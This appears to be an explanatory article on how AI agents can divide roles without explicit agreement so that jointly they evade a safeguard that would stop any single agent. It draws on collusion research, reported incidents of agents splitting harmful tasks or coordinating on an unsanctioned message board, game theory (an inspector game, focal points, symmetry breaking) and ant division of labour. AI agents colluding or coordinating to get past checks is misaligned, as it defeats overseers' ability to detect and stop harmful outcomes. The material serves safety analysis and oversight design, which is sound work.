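# Emergent role division among AI agents that jointly evade a safeguard

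## What does it mean for AI agents to divide roles against one check?

AI agents divide roles when they do different things that together produce one result. Companies that build software with AI often assign roles deliberately, for example by having one agent write code and another test it. Role division is emergent when nobody assigned the roles. It becomes a safety problem when it produces a result that a safeguard is meant to prevent, but no single agent does enough to trigger the safeguard. Work on this problem comes from economics, competition law, the study of social insects and, since language models began to act in groups, AI safety.

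Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that many safety properties of individual agents do not carry over to the group, and that a group may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. Testing each agent and finding it harmless is therefore not enough to show that the group is harmless.

### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Most agents now in use consist of a large language model and some software around it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes what happened and repeats. Two running copies of one model count as two agents because each has its own context, the text it is working from, although they may be identical at the start.

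An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. The rule can be written down explicitly or, as in a language model, be implicit in the trained network. It can also involve chance, so the same observations might lead to one action 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Two agents with the same policy can therefore act differently, either because they observed different things or because the random choice had a different result.

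A check is any safeguard that inspects conduct and can stop, reject or penalise it. Examples include a monitor that reads an agent's log, an audit, and a program that grades an agent's answers.

A role is a lasting pattern of behaviour that differs from the other agents' patterns and complements them. If ten agents each copy a tenth of a database, they have divided the work, but none has a role because they all behave alike. An agent that tests another agent's code only once doesn't have a role either.

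Collusion is harder to define. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes its ordinary meaning as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, called explicit or tacit depending on whether the parties communicate. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues leave out secret agreement, because the harm is the same without it, and intention, because they do not want to assume that artificial systems have any. Their definition compares two ways the agents might jointly behave, π and π′. The behavior π′ is collusive relative to π if U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim, where U is how well an agent does.

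Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that the formula needs a known utility for each agent, while it is unclear whether language models have coherent utilities. They instead let an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful. They also require that the agents communicate, and otherwise call the behavior coordination rather than collusion. But they count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so this disagreement concerns only agents that neither talk to nor watch each other.

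Agents can make correlated choices even without an agreement. The correlation requires information from somewhere, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that a common cause can supply it, and shared training is an obvious candidate. It is therefore useful to define collusion broadly, as joint conduct that benefits the agents at the expense of a rule or an overseer, with or without an agreement.

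### Where roles come from

In the simplest case, a person assigns the roles. The hacking group GTG-1002 did this with Anthropic's model Claude in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. By Anderson's account, the group had Claude break harmful tasks into harmless-looking pieces, which other copies of Claude then carried out. The copies did not need to coordinate because the plan came from outside.

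Agents can also negotiate roles by message. For example, one offers to test whatever another writes, and the other accepts. An investigator who can find and read these messages can see how the agents divided the roles.

In joint training, developers reward several agents for a common result over many rounds, and policies that complement each other earn more reward than policies that conflict. By the end, one agent may habitually do one part of the task and its partner the rest. They then divide the work without exchanging messages, because they learned the division during training. Economists worry about a similar process. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) hypothesizes that learning agents bidding in the same power market may come to coordinate at the consumer's expense, even if the firms that own them neither intend it nor know of it.

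Finally, agents may divide roles tacitly at run time, without having trained together or exchanging messages. Each adjusts its actions to what it sees the others do or expects them to do, as two strangers do at a narrow door. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) lists the tendency of copies of one model to act similarly as a possible explanation for apparent coordination between them. That tendency would explain copies doing the same thing, but it may hinder a division of roles, which requires them to act differently.

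Joint training and run-time adjustment both count as tacit coordination because neither involves explicit communication, but they leave evidence in different places. An investigator would search the history of the training run for signs of a learned role, and would examine what the agents could see at run time for signs of an improvised one.

How agents get their roles is also separate from how they coordinate afterwards. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a harmless example, a group of coding agents set up by a single prompt. Some agents look for problems and post them on a shared board, others fix those problems, others review the fixes, and a manager agent assigns tasks. The roles are assigned, but the agents coordinate day to day through the board, where each reacts to what the others have left.

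### Messages and traces

Explicit communication means messages that an agent sends to inform or direct another agent. A trace is a change in a shared environment that other agents can observe and react to, whether or not anyone meant it as a message. (Engineers also use "trace" in a different sense, for the log of an agent's run.) Coordination through traces is called stigmergy, a term biologists first used for termites building a nest. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) relays theorist Francis Heylighen's general account, which has four parts: an agent that acts, a medium in which the effects of the action persist, the trace itself, and a rule by which the trace prompts further action. Language-model agents have many such media, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues.

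A trace can be a mere sign, like a footprint, or a signal, like an arrow that a walker scratches in the mud for a friend. Tummolini, Mirolli and Castelfranchi simulated the shift from one to the other in *Stigmergic Cues and their Uses in Coordination*. Their agents first searched for resources individually, then adjusted to what the others did, and finally acted partly to tell the others what they could find in a risky environment. Traces were only signs in the second stage but became signals in the third. Tummolini and Castelfranchi (2007) observe in *Trace Signals* that this kind of signalling needs no dedicated channel, although the range of possible messages is limited. Awkwardly, the same mark can be a sign or a signal, depending on why the agent left it.

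If one agent saves an intermediate result to a file in a shared folder and a second agent uses it, has the first told the second something? Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) set up almost exactly this situation in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave each of four agents a short arithmetic problem and a store for named notes, which the instructions presented as a convenience for the agent's own work. No prompt mentioned other agents, but all four shared the same store, and two of them held halves of one problem. In one run, one of these two had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the other had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to submit the product of the two sums, 1326, but neither had its partner's number. Each saved its own sum, checked the store again, found the other sum under the name that the problem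 had used for it, and submitted 1326.

With OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, both partners got the answer right in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. When the experimenters gave every agent a private store that looked the same, the number fell to zero in both versions. So information passed from one agent to the other and changed what the reader did. But the evidence suggests that the writer didn't intend this. In all 50 runs at least one partner saved an intermediate result, and the same was true when nobody else could see the store. The researchers searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned any other party, and none of GPT-6 Astra's 100 did.

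On this evidence the file was a trace, since the agents were keeping notes that happened to have readers. The experiment used the same prompts in both conditions, so it cannot show what an agent would write if it knew about its readers, a question Abrahamsson and colleagues leave open. It also reveals little about how roles originate, because the experimenters split the problem themselves. But it does provide a usable test: a file is a trace if the agent would have left it with nobody there to read it, and a message if the agent left it for a reader, however odd the place. By that standard, the agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were communicating explicitly, since they coordinated on what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, call an unsanctioned message board. Outside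 the laboratory, the test is often impossible to run. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not even hold for agents whose communication can look very different from ours.

### When a group evades a check together

A group of agents jointly evades a check by dividing roles when the outcome needs contributions from several agents, their behaviours differ and complement each other, and the check would have stopped a single agent that did everything.

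Organisations have long separated duties, in the words of Reid and colleagues, "so that no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action". A company might pay its invoices using two agents and a check that blocks any payment requested and approved by the same agent. One agent requests payment for every invoice in the inbox, and the other approves every request whose form is complete. When a false invoice arrives, the company pays it. The check would have blocked the payment if either agent had done both jobs, but one agent requested it and the other approved it.

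A case must meet all of these conditions to count as role division against a check. If one agent's action was enough, the other agent did not contribute to the evasion. If both behaved alike, as with the ten agents and the database, the group may have evaded a limit, but without dividing roles. And if the check would have let one agent do everything, it was already too weak, and the division of roles does not explain the evasion.

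None of the conditions refers to what an agent wants, knows or has agreed to. The agents in the example need not know of each other. If neither gains anything from the payment, this is joint evasion without collusion. If both earn a reward for every invoice they clear, their conduct meets the broad definition of collusion, even without any intention to deceive. Reid and colleagues likewise use the word to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects.

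Intent does affect what happens when something disturbs the agents' habits. Agents whose habits merely happen to fit together will stop evading the check, at least until further training produces new habits that fit, while agents that aim at the outcome can be expected to look for another way. The note-keeping agents of Abrahamsson and colleagues look much more like the first kind. Their instructions included the clause "check your workspace again before submitting", and when the experimenters deleted it, the runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. A pair that intended to share results would presumably have looked again without the reminder.

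Intent also matters in law. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) explains that firms that follow each other's prices without communicating generally act lawfully unless someone can prove agreement or intent. The paper argues that this tolerance rests on the assumption that tacit collusion is difficult and unstable for people, and that this assumption does not hold for AI agents. Proof would also be hard to find. In one environment where collusion arose without instructions, Rose and colleagues found that the agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. A transcript that does not mention coordination is therefore poor evidence that the agents acted independently, though it is not evidence of a plot either.

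### The inspector example

A small game models the problem simply enough to allow calculation. Each of n initially identical agents chooses once whether to take an exposed role or hold back. An agent in the exposed role performs the step that the joint outcome depends on and that an inspector would recognise as a breach. The inspector then examines one agent, chosen uniformly at random, and sees only what that agent did. The group succeeds if exactly one agent took the role and the inspector examined a different one.

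Let xᵢ be 1 if agent i takes the role and 0 if it holds back, and let J be the agent the inspector examines. The agents succeed if and only if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = 1 and x_J = 0.

With four agents, the group fails if all of them hold back, because nobody has taken the role of doing the exposed step. It also fails if two or more take the role, no matter which agent the inspector picks, much as two people can spoil a line of a document by both editing it. If agent 3 alone takes the role, the group succeeds unless the inspector picks agent 3. "Success" is only a label for this outcome, and no agent has to want it.

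The game meets the conditions for joint evasion. The other agents contribute by holding back, which matters as much as the exposed step because a second volunteer would ruin the result. An agent working alone could never succeed, because the inspector would have nobody else to examine.

Agent 3 could come to take the exposed role in several ways. A person could tell it to, the four agents could agree on it by message, or earlier joint training could have given agent 3 the habit. Without any of these, each agent has to decide for itself whether it should be the one to take the role, working from the same instructions as the other three.

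## When does dividing roles pay a group?

In the inspector game, four agents that all do the same thing always fail, but if exactly one takes the exposed role, the group succeeds with probability 3/4. Other tasks offer no such gain. For example, when ten agents each copy a tenth of a database, giving them different roles wouldn't improve the copy.

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out which rewards make it worthwhile for agents to differ.

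### From effort to reward

Their model has N agents and M tasks. Agent i puts a non-negative amount of effort rᵢⱼ into task j, and each agent's amounts add up to at most 1. Effort can stand for anything that counts towards a task, such as troops sent to a battlefield or closeness to a target.

Two functions turn effort into reward. An inner function T takes all the efforts that went into one task and returns a score for that task. An outer function U takes the M task scores and returns the reward for the whole team:

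R = U(T₁(a₁), T₂(a₂), …, T_M(a_M)),

where aⱼ is the list of the N efforts that went into task j. Neither function depends on which agent or task is which, and more effort or a higher score never lowers the result.

Suppose a team has to find two lost objects. One good searcher is enough for each object, so the score for each search might be the largest effort any agent puts into it. If the objects are useless apart, the team's reward might be the lower of the two scores.

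The heterogeneity gain is ΔR = R_het − R_hom, where R_hom is the most a team can earn if every agent divides its effort in the same way, and R_het is the most it can earn without that restriction. The gain is never negative, because agents that are free to differ can also behave alike. It does not depend on whether the agents would ever find the better arrangement.

### Why the shape of the reward matters

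Dividing roles helps a group when spreading the same total effort less evenly raises the group's score. For example, two agents can split one unit of effort as (1, 0) or (½, ½). The first split is more unequal, and moving effort from its larger entry to its smaller one produces the second. Mathematicians say that (1, 0) majorizes (½, ½). In general, a list x majorizes a list y if both have the same total and, for every k, the k largest entries of x add up to at least as much as the k largest entries of y.

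A symmetric function is Schur-convex if the more unequal list never gets the lower value, and Schur-concave if it never gets the higher one. The sum of squares is Schur-convex, and gives 1 for (1, 0) and ½ for (½, ½). The sum of square roots is Schur-concave, and gives 1 for (1, 0) and about 1.41 for (½, ½). The average is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave, and gives ½ for each list. A function is "strictly" Schur-convex if the more unequal list always gets a higher value, unless the two lists contain the same numbers in a different order.

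Theorem 3.1 covers tasks that benefit from concentrated effort. If every inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the team's reward rises whenever any task score rises, then ΔR > 0 unless identical agents always do best by putting all their effort into a single task.

Starting from the best plan for identical agents, a group can redistribute its effort so that as many agents as possible work on only one task, while the total effort on each task stays the same. For example, two agents that each split their time evenly between two tasks become two specialists. Each task's score goes up because the effort on it is more concentrated. If every agent was already working full time on the same task, there is nothing to redistribute.

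When a task's score is the sum of the squares of each agent's effort on it, whether specialising helps depends on how the team's reward combines the scores. If two agents both split their effort evenly between two tasks, each task scores ¼ + ¼ = ½. If each agent works full time on a different task, each task scores 1. When the reward is the sum of the square roots of the scores, these specialists get 2, while agents that divide their effort identically get about 1.41, whatever the division. When the reward is the sum of the scores, specialising adds nothing, because two agents that both work full time on the first task also get 2.

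If every inner function is instead Schur-concave, ΔR = 0 (Theorem 3.2). In any plan, replacing each agent's effort on a task with the team's average effort on that task equalizes the efforts without changing their total, so no score falls. Identical agents can therefore match the best score any team can reach.

Amir and colleagues apply this theorem to a team version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each side spreads troops over several battlefields. In their version the opponent's strategy is fixed, and the chance of winning a battlefield depends only on the total number of troops the team sends there. It makes no difference whether one commander sends them all or two send half each, so commanders with different plans have no advantage. If troops from different commanders fought worse together, the inner function would become strictly Schur-convex, and specialising could help the team.

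Theorem 3.3 is about the outer function and needs a stronger assumption. Task scores must be non-negative, a task that nobody works on must score zero, and the scores must add up to the same constant C whatever the agents do. Under this assumption, ΔR = 0 if the outer function is strictly Schur-convex. The reward is then highest when one task has the entire total, which the agents can achieve by behaving identically and all working on that task.

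Roughly, then, dividing roles helps a team when each task goes better with concentrated effort and the team needs all of its tasks done. Many ordinary jobs fit this description. The theorems don't cover the inspector game, because they assume that extra effort never hurts, and in that game a second volunteer ruins the result.

### Two agents, two tasks

In the lost-objects example, a task's score is the largest effort either agent gives it, and the team earns the lower of the two scores. Theorem 3.1 does not cover this case, because raising the higher score does not change what the team earns, but the gain can be calculated directly. If both agents put c into the first task and 1 − c into the second, the scores are c and 1 − c, so the team earns at most ½, when the agents split their effort evenly. If each agent specializes in a different task, both scores are 1 and the team earns 1, a gain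 of ½.

If each task's score is instead the agents' average effort on it, the two scores always add up to 1, so the lower one again cannot exceed ½. Identical agents reach ½ by splitting their effort evenly, and specialists also reach ½, so the gain from dividing roles is zero, consistent with Theorem 3.2.

That changes if agents cannot split their effort and must each choose one task. Identical agents then leave one task undone and earn nothing.

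| A task scores the | Can agents split effort? | Identical agents earn | Specialists earn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest effort | yes | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| largest effort | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| average effort | yes | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| average effort | no | 0 | ½ | ½ |

In the first case, specialising is more valuable when there are more tasks. With M tasks and at least as many agents, identical agents can give each task only 1/M of their effort, so the gain from specialising is (M − 1)/M.

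### Whether learning agents find the gain

A theoretical gain from dividing roles is of little use to agents that never learn to achieve it. Amir and colleagues therefore trained teams by reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their policies to earn more reward. In some teams each agent had its own neural network, and in others all the agents shared one. They measured the gain as the difference in reward between the two kinds of team.

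The first experiment used a single-move game in which the agents observe nothing. With four agents and four tasks, and no agent able to split its effort, the measured gains matched the theory exactly: 1 and 0.25 where the team earned its lowest task score, 0.75 in one case where it earned the average, and zero elsewhere. When agents could split their effort, the theory predicted a gain of 0.75 in two cases, and the trained teams reached 0.69 and 0.72.

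The pattern also held when the agents had to move around. In one simulation, two agents steered towards two goals, and their closeness to a goal counted as effort. Under the rule from the lost-objects example, agents that shared a network headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks went to one goal each and received 0.21 more reward. In a game of tag with two chasers and two escapees, the same kind of reward came only when the chasers had caught both escapees, and it produced the largest gain, 3.47. A weaker predicted gain in tag is harder to trust because it measured 0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.44 over nine training runs. In a football drill, only part of the reward had the form the theory assumes, but the two rewards predicted to favour specialists still did so, with gains of 1.76 and 1.18.

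Separate networks can also lower a team's reward. In the single-move game with eight agents and eight tasks, one version rewarded the team only if all the agents chose the same task. The theoretical gain is zero, but teams with separate networks scored 0.75 lower on average than teams with a shared one. Amir and colleagues attribute this to slower learning and say that longer training removes the difference.

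They also used an algorithm that changed the reward to maximize the measured gain. It arrived at a Schur-convex inner function and a Schur-concave outer one, even when it started from the opposite combination. This is good support for the theory, because the algorithm worked only from the rewards that trained teams earned.

In another experiment with the two goals, the researchers gave the agents that shared a network a sensor for detecting nearby agents. The measured gain shrank as the sensor's range increased. This happened because the agents learned to use what they sensed to go to different goals and so no longer lagged behind, not because roles had become less valuable. Copies of a single policy can therefore earn the reward for specialising if they receive different observations. How copies come to differ when they all receive the same observations is a separate problem.

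### When agents get in each other's way

The benefit of dividing roles depends on more than the kind of reward, because two agents may be unable to do the same job at once even if the reward allows it. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines this obstacle by comparing specialists with generalists, which each carry out the whole task independently. Adding a second generalist nearly doubles the output if the two can work side by side, but if they keep queueing for the same equipment, they do better to take different parts of the job.

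The prediction adapts Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a program runs on several processors when part of it must run in sequence. Let f(i) be the fraction of the total time that subtask i takes, and Bᵢ the number of agents that can work on it at once. Adding an Nth agent speeds up the subtask by the factor

s(N, Bᵢ) = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ),

and the whole task by

S = 1 / Σᵢ [f(i) / s(N, Bᵢ)].

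For two agents, s is 2 if both can work on a subtask at once and 1 if they can't, so S lies between 1 and 2. Suppose cooking a soup takes half the time, and fetching and serving take the other half. With one pot, only one agent can cook at a time, so S = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33. With two pots, S is 2. The lower S is, the more Mieczkowski and colleagues expect agents to specialise.

They tested this in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents make and deliver soups as quickly as they can. They measured specialisation by comparing how often each agent performed actions such as filling a pot or serving a soup. The measure, called Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if both agents have the same mix of actions and 1 if they have no actions in common. They generated 3,200 kitchens with different floor plans, equipment and recipes, trained a pair of agents five times in each,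 and kept the most successful pair.

Specialisation fell as S rose, with a correlation of −0.486. A classifier that used S to sort the teams into specialists and generalists was right 74.2% of the time, but always guessing "specialist" would have done about as well, since about 75% of the teams were specialists. Its predictions of "generalist" were right only 46% of the time.

A second experiment used only small kitchens of equal size and gave clearer results. The correlation strengthened to −0.667, and the classifier's accuracy rose to 90.9%. That accuracy figure probably comes from very few cases, because one error in eleven would produce the published scores. Adding a second pot removed most of the division of labour. Average specialisation was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two, even though the recipes and the reward for each soup were the same.

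The prediction failed in larger kitchens. In a third experiment, the researchers added empty floor space without changing the best strategy. For a soup with three onions, that strategy was for both agents to be generalists. In the smallest kitchen, specialisation averaged 0.31 and the agents earned a reward of 13.7. In the largest, which also gave them more floor to explore, specialisation averaged 0.75 and the reward fell to 6.7. When the researchers held the explorable area constant, specialisation no longer rose reliably with kitchen size, though the reward still fell. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that a narrow role is easier to learn when exploring is difficult. If so, agents may divide a task because they failed to learn a better strategy.

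The formula assumes that agents are equally capable, that switching between subtasks takes no time or effort, and that subtasks never overlap. It also leaves out the effort of coordinating a larger team.

### Ordinary reasons to specialise

The two accounts suggest that role division is ordinary. It depends on how joint behaviour turns into reward, which is determined by both the scoring rule and practical limits such as the number of pots. Agents in a kitchen with one pot divide the work even though there is no safeguard to evade. An investigator who finds that two agents have settled into different roles has therefore learned something about their task or training, but little about whether they are evading a safeguard.

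A check can itself be one of the practical limits. With the two tasks scored by average effort, agents that can split their time gain nothing from specialising. If a rule bars any agent from working on both tasks, just as an agent requesting a payment may not approve it, each agent must choose one. This puts the team in the last row of the table, and the gain rises from zero to ½. The rule makes specialising worthwhile for honest agents, who need different roles to comply with it. The reward also favours those roles if the joint result is something the rule was meant to prevent.

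## How can agents settle into different roles without talking?

To divide roles, agents that start out identical have to come to act differently, a process computer scientists call symmetry breaking. In the inspector game, the group needs exactly one of its four agents to take the exposed role, but all four work from the same instructions, and the reward for dividing roles does not specify which agent should take which role.

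### Why identical agents stay identical

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that some networks of identical processors can never choose a leader. The standard example is a ring of processors that have no names or numbers, are linked only to their neighbours, and all run the same deterministic program, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance. *Leader Election*, a chapter on such networks, gives a short proof for processors that work in rounds. They all start in the same state. In each round they send and receive the same messages and do the same computation, so they finish the round in the same state, and one can declare itself the leader only if they all do.

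Angluin's own argument used a ring of four processors, as Itai and Rodeh recount in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. Processors on opposite sides of this ring are always in the same state, so when one becomes the leader, the one opposite does too. The election therefore either produces two leaders or never finishes. Angluin showed more generally, according to *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, that a network cannot elect a leader if it is a "covering" of a smaller one, meaning that each processor's immediate surroundings look just like those of some processor in the smaller network.

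The processors in these proofs can send each other as many messages as they like, so the obstacle to dividing roles is that they are identical. Two identical deterministic agents with an open channel would simultaneously make the same offer to do the testing, and then both withdraw it at once.

In the inspector game, identical deterministic agents that see the same things either all take the exposed role or all hold back, so the group always fails.

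### Private randomness

Itai and Rodeh's solution gives each processor its own random number generator. When *a* processors are still in the running, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, and all then learn how many candidates there are. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only those stay in the running for the next phase, and if there are none, all *a* try again. In a large ring this takes about 2.44 phases on average. Getting around Angluin's result this way means accepting that there is no upper limit on how long it might take.

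For this to work, all the processors must follow the same procedure, know how many of them there are, and observe the number of candidates. Itai and Rodeh's processors count the candidates by passing tokens around the ring, but agents that could see each other's actions would not need to send anything.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each copy of a model already has its own source of randomness. But the probabilities may be far from those that would divide the roles well. If each of four copies takes the exposed role with probability 0.99, the chance that exactly one takes it is about four in a million.

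### Precedent

Random choices become more useful when the same agents face the same problem repeatedly. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) studied players who have identical preferences and want only to coordinate. Players in indistinguishable positions have to use the same strategy, which is the game-theory version of Angluin's obstacle. But that strategy can include random choices, and once those choices have led the players to act differently, they can use the outcome as a precedent in later rounds.

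In the inspector game with two agents, each might take the exposed role with probability ½, so each round has a ½ chance that exactly one of them does. After the first round where this happens, their histories differ, and both can follow the rule "do what you did in the round that worked".

According to Goyal and Janssen's *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (1996), this requires players to see and remember every past action. The structure of the game and the players' rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

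Goyal and Janssen argue that coordinating once does not ensure that two players will coordinate again. They could keep their actions or alternate, and both plans work perfectly if both players follow the same one. But if the agent in the exposed role decides to keep it while its partner expects to take turns, both take the role in the next round. A longer record does not solve this, because any finite record fits many different rules. Haller and Crawford avoid the problem by assuming that the players choose a best pair of strategies together. Goyal and Janssen think this only moves the coordination problem to an earlier stage, since the players then need a convention for choosing between equally good pairs.

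They make a similar objection to a model by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in which players start with beliefs about each other and update them. These players learn to predict each other, but in the simplest version only if their initial beliefs gave some probability to what the other player is actually doing. A player who is sure that its partner will eventually switch can keep expecting a switch next time, even if the partner never switches.

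One exception is a game in which each player has three actions, each of which matches one of the other player's, and the players have no shared names for them. Both choose at random in the first round. If their actions don't match, each player rules out the action it just took and the action that would have matched its partner's. Each then has one action left, and these two match, so the players coordinate by the second round. Goyal and Janssen accept that this plan needs no further convention, because no other plan is as good. The plan doesn't help in the inspector game, where each agent has only two actions.

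Their objection is logically correct, but it may matter less for AI agents than for the perfectly rational strangers it was about. Copies of one model may well share a habit of repeating what worked, and if they do, they need no other convention to settle into different roles.

### Differences in position and context

Agents can also use differences that exist from the start. Dereniowski and Pelc (2012), in *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks*, studied identical agents that move around a network whose points have no labels. These agents can elect a leader only by exploiting asymmetries in their starting positions. They don't know the network or their place in it, so they have to explore and share what they learn when they meet.

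The task is much easier if each processor has a unique number, since the one with the highest number can lead. AI agents often have similar differences, such as their names, tools or places in a list. The agents that Amir and colleagues studied learned to head for different goals once they could sense each other, and they were also using a difference in what they observed.

A difference only helps if the agents respond to it in compatible ways. Each agent needs to know only its own number to follow the rule "number 1 takes the role", but to follow "the highest number takes the role", agent 3 also needs to know whether there is an agent 4. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but if agent 1 follows the first and agent 4 follows the second, both take the role. The rule therefore has to be common knowledge, and agents that have never talked need some way to arrive at the same one.

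### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can coordinate without talking by choosing a focal point, an option that each expects the others to find obvious. He asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal.

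In another of Schelling's informal experiments, three players had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. Nine of the 12 people in the first position wrote "ABC", as did 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third. If we drew one person at random from each group, all three would write "ABC" about 55% of the time. Three people choosing at random among the six possible orders would all agree about 3% of the time.

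In those tasks, everyone had to do the same thing. When agents need different roles, an obvious option can make matters worse. If taking the exposed role seems obvious to one of four identical agents, it probably seems obvious to the other three, and the group fails. A focal point helps divide roles only when it identifies which difference between the agents counts, as when everyone finds it natural that the first agent on a list goes first. Each agent must then see the list and expect the others to read it the same way.

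### When almost-common knowledge fails

Without full common knowledge, agents can fail to coordinate even when they are nearly certain of each other's plans, as in an example from Rubinstein's (1989) *The Electronic Mail Game*.

Two players each choose a safe or a risky action. Usually conditions are ordinary, and both do best to play safe. Occasionally an opportunity arises. Both players then gain if both take the risky action, say 1 each, but a player who takes it alone loses more, say 2. A player who plays safe during an opportunity gets 0.

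Only the first player learns whether there is an opportunity. If there is one, the first player's computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, which confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1%, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player can see how many messages their own computer sent.

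1. If the second player receives nothing, conditions are probably ordinary, so the second player plays safe.
2. Suppose the first player's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, which has a probability of 1%, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has a probability of 0.99%. The first explanation is slightly more likely, and if it is true, the second player plays safe. The risky action would therefore lose 2 more than half the time and gain 1 less than half the time, so the first player also plays safe.
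3. A second player whose confirmation went unanswered faces the same comparison one step later, and so does every player after that.

Both players therefore play safe even after a hundred confirmations, although each knows about the opportunity and knows that the other knows. If the opportunity were common knowledge, they could both take the risky action and gain.

Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and it depends on strong assumptions. The loss from acting alone has to be larger than the gain from acting together, and both players have to follow the argument through every step. Agents that stop reasoning after two or three steps might go ahead with the plan and succeed. The example is a reason to doubt that repeated confirmation makes a plan secure, but it isn't a reason to expect real agents to fail to carry it out.

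### Response thresholds

Ants divide work without common knowledge. The biologists Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg proposed the response-threshold model as a possible explanation. *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* describes the model as follows. Each task gives off a stimulus, such as the hunger signals of larvae, and each worker has a threshold for responding to it. Workers with low thresholds respond first. If they cannot keep up, the stimulus grows until workers with higher thresholds join in.

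Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, give the probability that an idle worker with threshold θ takes up a task with stimulus s as

P = s^η / (s^η + θ^η),

where η determines how sharply the response rises around the threshold. If all n workers are equally efficient, the stimulus changes from one time step to the next according to

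s(t + 1) = s(t) + δ − α·k(t)/n,

where k(t) is the number of workers doing the task, δ is how fast the need grows and α is how effective the work is.

Suppose η is 2, the stimulus is 2, and two workers have thresholds of 1 and 4. The first responds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. If the first worker then lowers the stimulus to 1 by doing the task, the probabilities become 0.5 and about 0.06. The first worker's effort makes the second much less likely to do the task, so the two settle into different roles. Each worker needs to observe only the stimulus and needn't know that the other exists.

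*Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* points out that the original version of the model assumed two groups of workers from the start. That version explains how small differences between workers turn into a division of labour, but not how the differences first arise (symmetry breaking). In some later versions, a worker becomes more likely to repeat a task it has already done, so early chance differences can grow into roles.

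In *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether nearly identical animals take different roles. They formed 36 colonies of four or eight clonal raider ants, all the same age and with almost the same genes. They placed a dead ant of another species in each colony three times and recorded which workers tried to sting it. Some workers were consistently more aggressive than others. In colonies of eight, the correlation between workers' ranks was 0.28 from the first trial to the second and 0.46 from the second to the third. In colonies of four, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.41, though the first could be chance. Workers also differed more from each other in the larger colonies.

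Correlations of this size suggest that the ants had leanings more than fixed jobs. Li and colleagues attribute the correlations to different thresholds, which is plausible because they corrected for how often each ant met the intruder. But they inferred the thresholds from the behaviour, and it is still unclear why near-identical ants differed.

Ulrich and colleagues tracked 120 colonies of the same species and found that thresholds do not fully explain how workers divide tasks. Colonies of one genotype spent more time at the nest than colonies of another, and young colonies spent more time there than old ones. If workers differed only in their thresholds, the average worker should spend the same amount of time on each task in every colony, because every colony has the same work to do. Workers of two genotypes also behaved more alike when mixed than when kept apart, while large and small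 workers behaved less alike when mixed. The model could reproduce all these patterns only after the researchers also let workers differ in efficiency and larvae differ in how much care they demand.

Threshold rules are good at getting roughly enough workers to a task over time, but the inspector game needs exactly one volunteer at one moment. A threshold rule could achieve that only if the first agent to respond removed the stimulus before a second one reacted.

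### Reactions to traces

Sometimes one agent's work prompts another's. In the ant *Ectatomma ruidum*, some workers sting prey and others carry the corpses away. *Sting, Carry and Stock* describes models in which doing one part of a job makes that part less urgent and the next part more so. Stinging leaves fewer live prey and more corpses, and the corpses draw in carriers. The ants have to observe the prey and the corpses, but they don't need to watch each other or share knowledge of a plan.

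Software agents can divide work in the same way. An agent that opens an empty shared folder may write a program, and an agent that arrives later and finds the program without tests may write the tests. They can act differently even with identical instructions, because the first agent's work changed what the second one saw.

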